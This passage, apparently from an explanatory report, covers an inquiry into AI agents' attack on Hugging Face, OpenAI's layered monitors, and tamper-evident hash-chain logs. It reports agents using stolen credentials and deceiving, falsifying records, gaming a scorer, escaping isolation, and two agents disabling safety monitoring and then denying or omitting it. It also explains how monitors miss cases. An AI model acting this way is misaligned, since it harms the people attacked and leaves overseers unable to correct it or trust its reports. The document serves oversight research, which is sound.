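A subtler problem was that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious changes to a private Hugging Face project and described them as harmless. The analyst's report didn't make clear that the agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues call the report substantially misleading. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the report might have been too harsh because the other agents on the message board had approved the proposal. The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was lying.

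This bias weakens some findings more than others. The investigators conclude that agents often planned to get around automated checks but rarely tried to deceive people. Sol found only a few weak examples of attempts to deceive people, but so would an analyst that reads agents too charitably. The same bias could exaggerate other findings, for instance by making the agents' teamwork sound more impressive than it was.

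The investigators also had no protection against an analyst that deliberately misled them. Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack and cooperated with other agents in work they knew was out of bounds. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says the researchers don't believe the model deceived them but can't confirm that it didn't. The writer Robin Sloan describes in *Digital pantograph* how easy such a deception would be. A model asked to search related models' transcripts for misdeeds could report that it had read everything and found nothing.

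To catch such omissions, a person has to read some passages that the analyst didn't choose. The investigators read a few random ones, but most of what they read came through Sol.

Sloan thinks even an honest AI analyst has a drawback, because it answers the questions it receives, while people who read the documents themselves also come up with new ones. The discovery of the falsified records supports this view, since the investigators thought of searching for them only after following up other results. Greenblatt says that until almost the end, they lacked parts of the story they now consider central.

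Despite these faults, the investigators say that a similar inquiry would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had. They also believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time wouldn't have made most of the AI analysts' errors, but the work would have taken decades with this much material. The realistic alternative was to read a few transcripts closely, which would have shown how some of the agents reasoned but not that about 700 had joined the attack.

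Ordinary software took over some of the work, as Simon Willison recommends. It used fixed text patterns to sort about 93% of the message-board entries into types, such as questions, results and pieces of files. This made the sorting repeatable, but AI analysts had written most of the patterns, and the investigators didn't have time to inspect each one.

### Tracing messages to their authors

The investigators' best check was to compare two separate records, the message board and the agents' transcripts. A message on the board should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. If that transcript is missing from the collection, the investigators haven't seen everything.

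The investigators made this comparison on their second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of the break-in. They picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only 3 of those 15 to their writers. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced 6. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and could trace 25% of them. So most of the relevant activity had taken place in transcripts that the investigators had never seen.

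OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had selected them with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the exact action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

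Missing stretches of transcript explain most of the six partial matches. In three cases, for example, the author's transcript ended before the time of the message.

AI analysts did the searching here too, but a person can easily check a match by comparing the message with the action in the transcript. An analyst that claimed false matches would likely be caught, and one that missed real matches would make the collection look less complete than it was.

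Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. With one failure in 100, a standard calculation puts the true share between about 94.6% and nearly 100%, so their conclusion is plausible but slightly stronger than the sample alone can support. The test also can't detect agents that never used the main board. The investigators know that some agents communicated elsewhere but believe this was a small part of the total.

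The larger collection of transcripts changed the investigators' account. According to Greenblatt, they learned only on their third visit about the falsified records, the agent that had organised much of the research into cheating, and how the agents' projects fitted together. If they had stopped after two days, as planned, their report would have contained none of this, and better AI analysts couldn't have made up for the missing transcripts.

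The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the analysts estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The estimates also agreed well with the true times of 20 actions, which OpenAI supplied.

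The message board wasn't a fully independent record. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it, so they could have deleted or changed messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators think this is unlikely, because agents had little reason to do it and the attempts in the transcripts failed, but they can't rule it out. Hugging Face's account is more independent, at least on one point. Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access then.

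The findings therefore differ in how easily someone with the same data could check them:

| Finding | Basis | What a check would take |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the main board | A text search of the transcripts | Run the search again |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Sol's classification of the transcripts | Read a sample of those it counted and those it didn't |
| Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer | Sol's labels, which the investigators had no time to inspect in detail | Reread the relevant parts of 100 transcripts |
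| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Sol found few examples | Look for examples that Sol missed |

Someone outside OpenAI can't do any of this, because the transcripts stayed with the company. Even the investigators say in footnotes that they couldn't confirm some details of the episodes they added to their report while away from OpenAI's offices. In one episode, agents pressed another agent to sacrifice its own task for the group, and the investigators aren't sure whether it did.

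### The limits that OpenAI set

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, limiting it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. That scope excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

The two sides agreed on seven questions about the attack, such as which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resemble questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. The investigators weren't to ask some of METR's other questions, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.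 They also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

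The agreement gave readers one useful protection. At the start of the report, the investigators state whether OpenAI removed anything important without properly describing it in the text, and they say it didn't. A reader who trusts them can be fairly confident that the redactions don't hide a different conclusion. The statement doesn't cover questions the investigators were never allowed to ask.

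The investigators' 91-page analysis appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand and had no mandate to check it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), much of the commentary that followed was about why the investigators had only six days on site, why OpenAI had kept the earlier break-ins out of scope, and why OpenAI's own monitoring hadn't been better.

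The investigators take a more favourable view. They praise OpenAI for bringing them in while its own inquiry was still under way, answering questions openly and providing additional data, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. Their only compensation was free use of Sol.

The investigators also admit to a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this influenced their judgment during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting this, but the conflict is a real weakness, because a company that can decline the next investigation has some influence over this report even if it redacts nothing.

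So the praise and the criticism are both reasonable. OpenAI went well beyond the access it had first offered, and without the third visit the public would know much less. The company still chose the period and the questions, supplied all the data, and made the final decision on what could be published. The report is good evidence about how the agents behaved for about a week, but it provides almost none about whether OpenAI had them under control.

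### The same model on both sides

About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. The rest were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI has since locked away, so the investigators couldn't question it or experiment on it.

The analysts were therefore the same model as a small minority of the agents they judged and came from the same developer as the rest. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the internal model. This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how similar that model is to Sol, and so how independent the analysts were. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme counts only the lowest of three grades, so the overlap between analysts and agents would lower the investigation's grade however independent the three researchers were.

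A model from another developer might have been better for at least some of the work. Wijk and colleagues don't say whether OpenAI would have allowed this. Sending the transcripts to a competitor would have exposed the secrets OpenAI was trying to protect, but OpenAI could have run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Some models might also have refused the work. Sol's safety filters obstructed the analysis of hacking until OpenAI gave the investigators a version without them. In Hall and Thompson's tests, two Claude models refused to label transcripts.

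Experiments on other tasks suggest that such overlap matters. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models such as GPT-4 could often recognise their own summaries. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the ones that recognised their own text most reliably also favoured it most.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues extended this to different models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They counted two models as similar if the models made the same mistakes more often than expected from their accuracy alone. AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to them in this sense. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

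Buying the supervisor from another company may therefore not be enough. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models shared many errors even across developers.

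These experiments mostly used exam questions, summaries and job applications, so the same percentages may not apply to transcripts of agents breaking into a company. But the case of the malicious proposal shows how the problem can look in practice. When the investigators asked the same model for a second opinion, it was even more lenient than the first.

### When two monitors miss the same cases

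If two monitors each miss 10% of misbehaviour, 1% gets past both when their errors are independent, and 10% when they miss the same cases. Real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. For example, if each misses half of what the other misses, 5% gets past both.

A company might try to find out how many cases it is missing from how well its monitors agree. Ecologists count fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many of a second catch carry a mark. Suppose that 1,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, so that each monitor catches 900 of them. If their errors are independent, 810 of these appear on both lists, and the estimated total is:

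900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000

This is correct. The two lists together contain 990 different transcripts, so the company learns that it has missed about 10. But the method goes wrong if the errors overlap:

| Chance that one monitor misses what the other missed | Transcripts both catch | Transcripts both miss | Company's estimate of what both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 810 | 10 | 10 |
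| 50% | 850 | 50 | about 3 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 900 | 100 | 0 |

As the overlap grows, more misbehaviour gets past both monitors while the company's estimate falls.

Bad cases found by other means can show how much two monitors' misses overlap. Suppose investigators used the logs of a company that had been attacked to identify 200 agents as intruders. They could then count how many of those agents' transcripts neither monitor had flagged. If each monitor misses 10%, both should miss about 2 of the 200 when their errors are independent, and 20 when their errors coincide.

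## How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI had monitors for misbehaving agents before the July attack on Hugging Face, but they weren't running on the test of hacking ability where the attack began, so they couldn't flag it. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March the company described a system in which its GPT-5.4 Thinking model read coding agents' actions and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people.

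OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to such tests. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 29 October, describes the new system. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, such as deceiving someone, acting without permission or manipulating a test. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company says the new system would have alerted its staff in July, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

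### The four layers

The system has four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The early layers examine a lot of activity using little computing power, while the later ones use more on fewer cases.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. As a language model writes, it computes many numbers, called activations, that never appear in the transcript. A probe is a small classifier that checks these numbers for patterns that tend to accompany misbehaviour. OpenAI has tuned its probes to catch as much as possible, so they also raise many false alarms. A reviewer can use a probe's output to decide where to look, but that output is weak evidence, because nobody can tell from a pattern of activations that the billing agent deleted the wrong folder.

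OpenAI is still studying whether the probes react to unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. This catches few of the cases the probes miss, but it helps OpenAI estimate how many there are. If layer 1 finds 10 bad cases in the sample, the probes have probably missed about 200 in total, plus any that layer 1 can't recognise either.

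OpenAI employees' use of Codex and the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's most advanced models both skip the probes and go straight to layer 1, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool calls, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. For advanced training and internal Codex use, it runs whenever the agent finishes a turn or condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. A flag from this layer is easier to verify than a probe's score, because a person can read the text the model read.

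Layer 2 is an agent that investigates what layer 1 flagged. It can read the worker agent's whole history, look up what a test was for, and write and run code in an isolated environment. The test's purpose matters because breaking into a program is the assigned task in a hacking test but a serious violation almost anywhere else. OpenAI uses a security investigator, which looks for cases that someone may have to stop, and an alignment investigator, which looks for behaviour worth studying. This layer adds an account of the sequence of events that a person can compare with the transcript.

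Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including internal Codex use, tests and reinforcement learning. It compares the transcript with network logs, other automatic measurements from OpenAI's computers and information about earlier incidents, then decides whether to alert a person. For other work, the security investigator in layer 2 can raise the alert itself. Alignment reviewers also compare reports from many cases, so they may notice patterns that no single transcript would reveal.

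### Why the network log is a different kind of evidence

Layers 0 to 2 mostly use material from the agent's own run, including its activations, reasoning and commands. Other systems write the network log and record a connection whether or not the agent mentions it.

Suppose the billing agent reports that it tested the new database only on a local copy, but the network log records a connection to the live payment service during the test. A person can see the contradiction without trusting the agent or the AI supervisors. The log can also supply details missing from an accurate transcript, as system records did for Bühler and colleagues.

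A network log usually can't show why two computers communicated. Agents might also be able to change the log. This is a practical concern at OpenAI because the agents in July gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

The log's use is also limited by when it is checked. According to both news accounts, layer 3 receives cases that earlier layers have already flagged as suspicious. Comparing the log with the transcript can confirm or refute the suspicion, but a connection that left no suspicious trace in the transcript would never prompt that comparison. To find such connections, a company has to start from the log and look for outside connections from environments that should have none. OpenAI may well do this as part of its normal network security.

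### What a chain of layers loses

Each layer removes false alarms but also some real cases, which later layers can't recover. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a million stretches of agent activity go straight to layer 1, and 100 of them contain misbehaviour. Each layer passes on 90% of the real cases it receives. Layer 1 also passes on 2% of the harmless ones it receives, layer 2 passes on 5%, and layer 3 passes on 10%.

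| After | Real cases left | False alarms left | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 (reads the conversation and reasoning) | 90 | about 20,000 | 0.4% |
| Layer 2 (investigates) | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Layer 3 (compares with the logs) | 73 | about 100 | 42% |

People now have about 173 alerts to read instead of 20,000, and nearly half of them are real. But the layers have dropped 27 of the 100 real cases, even though each layer kept nine out of ten of those that reached it. The loss would be smaller if most of the real cases that survive layer 1 were obvious, because later layers would rarely drop those.

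### Which work the monitors cover

OpenAI has quickly expanded its monitoring. In August, Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* reported that OpenAI had begun requiring monitoring for all use of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, and for reinforcement learning and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the increase varies a lot with the kind of work.

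By the end of October, according to Diario TI, the system covered every reinforcement learning run, every test and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as Astra. It also covered all internal Codex traffic and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, makes the broader claim that the system covers all internal deployments in which models have tools.

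These are the company's own statements, and an earlier one proved too optimistic. Tarre reported that in March OpenAI put the unmonitored share of its coding agents' traffic below 0.1%, a figure that could include only the gaps the company knew about. METR and Redwood Research, which tested the system as it stood in July, found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that was supposed to be monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

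Anthropic had a comparable gap. According to a comparison of three AI companies by Diario TI (2026), Anthropic reviews some of its internal traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and that traffic included the incidents in which its models reached outside systems during security tests. At that rate, a single bad transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled.

### When an alert reaches a person

If paging is on, the most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. The responders can examine the evidence, inspect the affected systems and contain the incident. But false alarms are still too common for OpenAI to page people around the clock for everything, so the arrangements depend on the kind of work:

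| Work under watch | Who receives an alert, and when |
|---|---|
| Training of the most advanced models | A responder at OpenAI, at any hour |
| Other monitored work inside OpenAI | A responder at OpenAI, during office hours |
| Internal Codex use | Nobody, because paging is off |
| Customers' use of the most capable models | The customer, if the customer has set this up; OpenAI's staff don't routinely review cases |

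Agents also work outside office hours. A 40-hour work week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so if alerts arrive evenly, more than three quarters come when nobody is on duty. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday would wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday.

Automatic pauses can cover some of this time. Certain critical alerts already pause the affected work while the investigation continues. OpenAI is also building a safeguard that would pause an agent's work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. When nobody is there to respond, the agent would then stop instead of continuing, and somebody would have to decide to let it resume. False alarms would also become more disruptive, since each one that arrives at night would halt legitimate work.

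OpenAI runs a reduced version of the system for customers, on models that cross its critical threshold for hacking ability. It can pause a conversation and show the user why. It covers only one of the two main interfaces through which programmers use the models with tools, and agreements not to retain a customer's data can limit what it monitors. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's documentation for customers, describes a flag as a sign that actions need review and doesn't treat it as proof that anyone broke a rule. It also warns that the monitoring can miss problems.

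### The replay of the July attack

OpenAI tested the new monitors on the recorded behaviour of the July agents. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. OpenAI believes its staff could have stopped the agents in the meantime. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result.

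The replay shows that the July records contained enough for this system to recognise the problem. This matters because better coverage would have been of little use if the new monitors had missed an attack by hundreds of agents. But the test was an easy one, since OpenAI strengthened the system after the attack, with the attack in mind, and uses recorded incidents to evaluate its monitors. So the result can't show how the system would do on a kind of incident that nobody at OpenAI has seen.

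A recording also can't show how agents would respond to a real monitor. The July agents put much of their effort into fooling an automated scorer that they wrongly believed was reading their transcripts, so they might have written and acted differently if they had known about a real monitor. The published result covers only one alert and doesn't include a count of the false alarms that the same settings would have raised on ordinary work that week. Responders who had already dismissed many false alarms might have dismissed the real alert too.

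The 30 hours also depend on someone being there to receive the alert. The July attack began in a test, and alerts from tests page people only during office hours. If a similar escape happened on a Friday evening and no automatic pause applied, the agents could breach the outside company on Sunday, and the responder would not read the alert until Monday.

An incident in September provides better evidence, because nobody knew about it in advance. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most advanced models while it improved the isolation. Detection, human review and response have therefore all worked together at least once under real conditions, although we can't tell from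 this incident how many other escapes went unnoticed.

OpenAI would have to publish detection rates for that, and Diario TI found none in its account. The company tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and concedes that this was partly because it had optimised the monitor's instructions for Sol. "Significantly more" could mean a detection rate of 95% instead of 80%, or 40% instead of 25%.

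Google DeepMind has proposed three measures for this kind of monitoring: coverage, ability to detect misbehaviour, and response time. OpenAI has published a good deal about coverage and response time, but not its monitors' detection rates. Outsiders can therefore tell that the monitors examine a great deal of activity, but not how much misbehaviour they miss.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from 3 December, acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to show up. OpenAI therefore also tries to provoke failures, by giving what it calls auditor agents a lot of computing power to change a model's tasks and surroundings until the model misbehaves. Models tested this way have used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records to replace lost ones. Because OpenAI knows when it has provoked a failure,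 it can count how often its safeguards catch one. The counts would be a good guide to ordinary use only if provoked failures resemble spontaneous ones, which they may not, because models sometimes recognise an artificial setting.

### Two agents that weakened the monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring earlier that month while doing ordinary engineering work. OpenAI had begun publishing such cases in September under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme that started with six reports.

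On 3 October, an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol was preparing test tasks from feedback that employees had written in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The researcher had told it not to post anything there. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the agent first concluded that this instruction didn't apply to automatic safety alerts, and a second agent working under it agreed. The first agent then reversed its decision and had the alerts turned off. The monitor kept recording its findings, but they no longer reached anyone. The agent truthfully told the researcher that it had sent no messages, but didn't mention that the alerts were off.

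On 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent was copying part of a program from an existing example. Although another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, it removed the monitoring and reported that the work was finished. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

After the first case, someone who thought to look could still have found the monitor's records, but in the second, the new version of the program would have produced none. OpenAI has seen several more cases in which a monitored agent launched other work with monitoring turned off.

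OpenAI explained that the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. This description is plausible, since "Don't post in Slack" can be read literally, and Google DeepMind reports that most of the events its own prototype monitor flagged in about a million coding tasks came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal.

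A misread instruction is less convincing as a full explanation. Both agents had considered keeping the monitoring, and the Astra agent had an explicit warning against disabling it. A misread instruction also doesn't explain the false denial afterwards, though the agent might have lost track of work it had delegated. OpenAI says it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation".

OpenAI wants to find out whether its models don't understand why monitoring matters or tend to avoid it. It plans to use paired tests. These could give an agent the same ambiguous instruction twice, once where the obstacle is a monitor and once where it is an unimportant component. An agent that merely reads instructions too broadly should remove both about equally often. OpenAI also plans to restart agents many times from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and to examine their activations.

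Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately, and nothing stopped either run automatically. OpenAI already required a supervisor called Auto-Review for all internal Codex use, with general instructions to block attempts to get around security measures. It has now added specific instructions about monitoring. These should help with attempts like these two, but Auto-Review still depends on a language model to recognise future attempts.

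OpenAI also plans to require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for the monitoring of every category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement. This change depends less on judgment, because software can check whether a monitor is connected without having to decide what an agent intended by removing it or whether to believe the agent's denial.

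### The weakness of reading an agent's reasoning

Layer 1 reads the chain of thought, which has often worked because models tend to be surprisingly open about their plans there. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that wrote "Let's hack" before they cheated on a task. But if training penalises reasoning that reveals a plan to cheat, a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by leaving the plan out of its reasoning. In the paper's experiments, such penalties improved behaviour somewhat in the short run, but most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent.

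OpenAI therefore leaves a model's reward unchanged when its monitors flag a training attempt, and keeps that attempt in the training data. This removes one incentive for the model to hide misbehavior, but if the model earned its reward by cheating, training still strengthens the cheating until someone fixes the task. OpenAI also uses changes in the number of flags during training to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. If flags decline after OpenAI modifies a run, the model may be misbehaving less, or it may have become harder to catch.

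OpenAI says that even with this precaution, its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. According to Diario TI's comparison, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely heavily on reading the chain of thought, and all three warn that this may become less useful.

An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor when the agent hides nothing. METR examined an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 model and found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when it couldn't, probably because it accepted the agent's justification for them. The agents in October also had reasons for what they did, and a monitor with the same context might find "the user said no messages" as persuasive as the agent did.

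METR's auditors became noticeably worse at detecting deliberate underperformance when they couldn't see the agent's reasoning, so hiding it from every monitor would also be a mistake. A company could instead run two reviewers, one with the reasoning and one without, and investigate when they disagree. This would use more computing power and produce more alerts.

The probes and the network logs are less exposed to this problem because neither depends on what the agent chooses to write. But the probes don't cover advanced training or internal Codex use, and the logs are checked only after layer 1 has flagged something. In those settings, if an agent gives layer 1 a convincing excuse, its account may never be compared with the logs.

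## Records that agents and supervisors cannot alter unnoticed

Comparing an agent's account with a log is useful only if the agent couldn't have changed the log. Investigators of the July attack found falsified tool records in some transcripts. A company that wants to establish later what its agents did therefore needs records that neither the agents nor their supervisors can alter unnoticed.

Such records are needed because whoever acts should not be the only source on what happened. *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest* traces this principle through older professions. A listed company can't audit its own accounts, and when a police officer collects evidence, other people document each transfer. The essay adds that human employees leave traces in many systems they don't control, such as door badges and email servers, while an agent can read a database, write a file and send a message within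 seconds through one platform that keeps the only log. This slightly overstates the difference, because a mail server usually keeps its own log whoever uses it, though such logs cover only the actions that pass through the systems keeping them.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) applies the principle to chains of agents. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent, and the user can't tell which agent went wrong. In the proposed design, the user's software, each agent and each outside service record their own part, and a shared identifier links the records. A store separate from the agents holds the records.

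### A chain of three entries

A hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

A log can use hashes to tie each entry to all the earlier ones, a method that *NovaFabric* (2026) traces to Haber and Stornetta's work on dating digital documents. Beside each entry, the log stores this value:

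h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the billing agent's log has three entries, and someone later changes the second from "Deleted the old test data" to "Listed the old test data". The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters, but real SHA-256 hashes have 64.

| Original entry | Stored value | Value recomputed after the change |
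|---|---|---|
| 1. Ran the program's tests | h(1) = 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Deleted the old test data | h(2) = a94b | 52d0 |
| 3. Reported that the move was complete | h(3) = e603 | 1f8d |

If the forger changes only the text, anyone who recomputes h(2) gets 52d0, which doesn't match the stored a94b. If the forger replaces h(2) as well, h(3) no longer matches, because it depends on h(2). But a forger who can write to the whole log can also replace h(3), which makes the log consistent again. A reader can then detect the forgery only by comparing the log's last value with a copy of the original, e603, kept where the forger can't change it.

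The company therefore has to give a copy of the latest value to someone else, such as an auditor, a customer or a timestamping service. That one value protects the whole log up to that point. It also reveals whether entries have been removed from the end. Without it, a forger could delete entry 3 and leave a valid chain of two. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that controls agents' permissions from a separate machine, acknowledges the same limit. The system's chain reveals ordinary edits and deletions, but only an outside copy of the latest value reveals that an administrator has rewritten everything.

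Entries remain vulnerable until the company lodges the next value. If it lodges one every hour, a forger may be able to rewrite the record of up to an hour of activity.

### Proving that one entry is among a million

Checking a chain from the beginning requires every entry. This is inconvenient for a customer who wants to confirm one action out of a million, and the company may not want to reveal the rest. A Merkle tree avoids the need for every entry by combining hashes in pairs.

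With four entries, the log first hashes each one, which gives A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. Finally it hashes AB and CD together to get the root, which the company lodges with someone else. To prove later that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the customer an inclusion proof, which here consists of only D and AB:

1. The customer hashes entry 3 and gets C.
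2. The customer hashes C with D and gets CD.
3. The customer hashes AB with CD and compares the result with the lodged root.

If the two match, entry 3 was in the log when the company lodged the root. The customer learns nothing about the text of the other entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

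The tree can also show that the company has only added entries. When the log grows from four entries to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root combined with one hash that covers the four new entries. Anyone who kept the old root needs only that one hash to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged.

### The precedent of website certificates

Merkle trees already protect the system of certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. If an authority mistakenly gives a fraudster a certificate for a bank's address, the fraudster can impersonate the bank.

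*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed public logs of all certificates. When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time, and browsers reject certificates that come without one. A bank can watch the logs for certificates it never ordered. This makes it hard for anyone to use a mistakenly issued certificate without the bank finding out, though the logs don't prevent the mistake. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates.

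Part of this success would be hard to repeat with AI agents. Authorities have a strong reason to log every certificate because browsers won't accept unlogged ones, whereas an agent can delete a folder whether or not anyone logs the deletion. To create a similar incentive, a company could make its storage system block every deletion until the log has returned a receipt. A bank also knows which certificates it ordered, while an outsider reading the billing agent's log may not know which folders the agent was supposed to delete.

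The log's operator could also cheat by showing different versions to different people. The 2013 document says that users can detect this by comparing roots. But the newer standard by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, leaves the methods for such comparisons outside its scope and says that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. A company that lodges its agents' records with a single custodian asks outsiders to trust that custodian in the same way.

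### Logs for AI agents and what they cost

Several people proposed standards for agent logs in 2026. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for entries, and *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) builds a log on the newer certificate standard. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the company that runs the agents sign the records and an independent custodian keep them. Like Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, these are individuals' drafts with no official standing, and each expires after six months unless its author renews it.

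In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a working prototype and measured its costs. The prototype chains the entries and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them. For each tree, it records a value on a public blockchain that covers that tree and all earlier ones. Many computers jointly maintain the blockchain's database so that no single party can change it.

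| Cost | Plain log | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time to record an entry | 20 millionths of a second | 48 millionths of a second |
| Storage per entry | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Lodging the values for 100,000 entries | None | $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain, $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain |

The fleet of 30,000 agents in the earlier example takes 43.2 million actions a day, so at these rates it would need about 22 gigabytes of storage a day. Lodging a value for every 100 entries on the low-cost blockchain would cost about $990 a day. But the cost depends only on how many values the company lodges, not on how many entries each value covers, so a single log for the whole fleet with one value a minute would cost about $3.30 a day. Either option is much cheaper than paying people to review even 1% of the actions.

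The measurements come mostly from artificial workloads on a single computer, and the dollar figures depend on assumed blockchain fees. Entries that include long command outputs would take more space. Still, the overhead, including fees, would have to be many times higher to justify not keeping such a log.

The researchers also tampered with logs of 10,000 entries. The chain alone revealed edits at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed the edit to the last entry because no entry came after it, but the Merkle trees detected that edit. When the researchers made a second, internally consistent version of the log, only the lodged values revealed it.

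For a company's internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient, without a blockchain, if it is kept in storage that nobody can overwrite. A timestamping service or a transparency log may suit two companies better than a blockchain if they already agree on an auditor. A blockchain has a particular advantage when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral party, but the researchers didn't test the alternatives.

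### Who keeps the records

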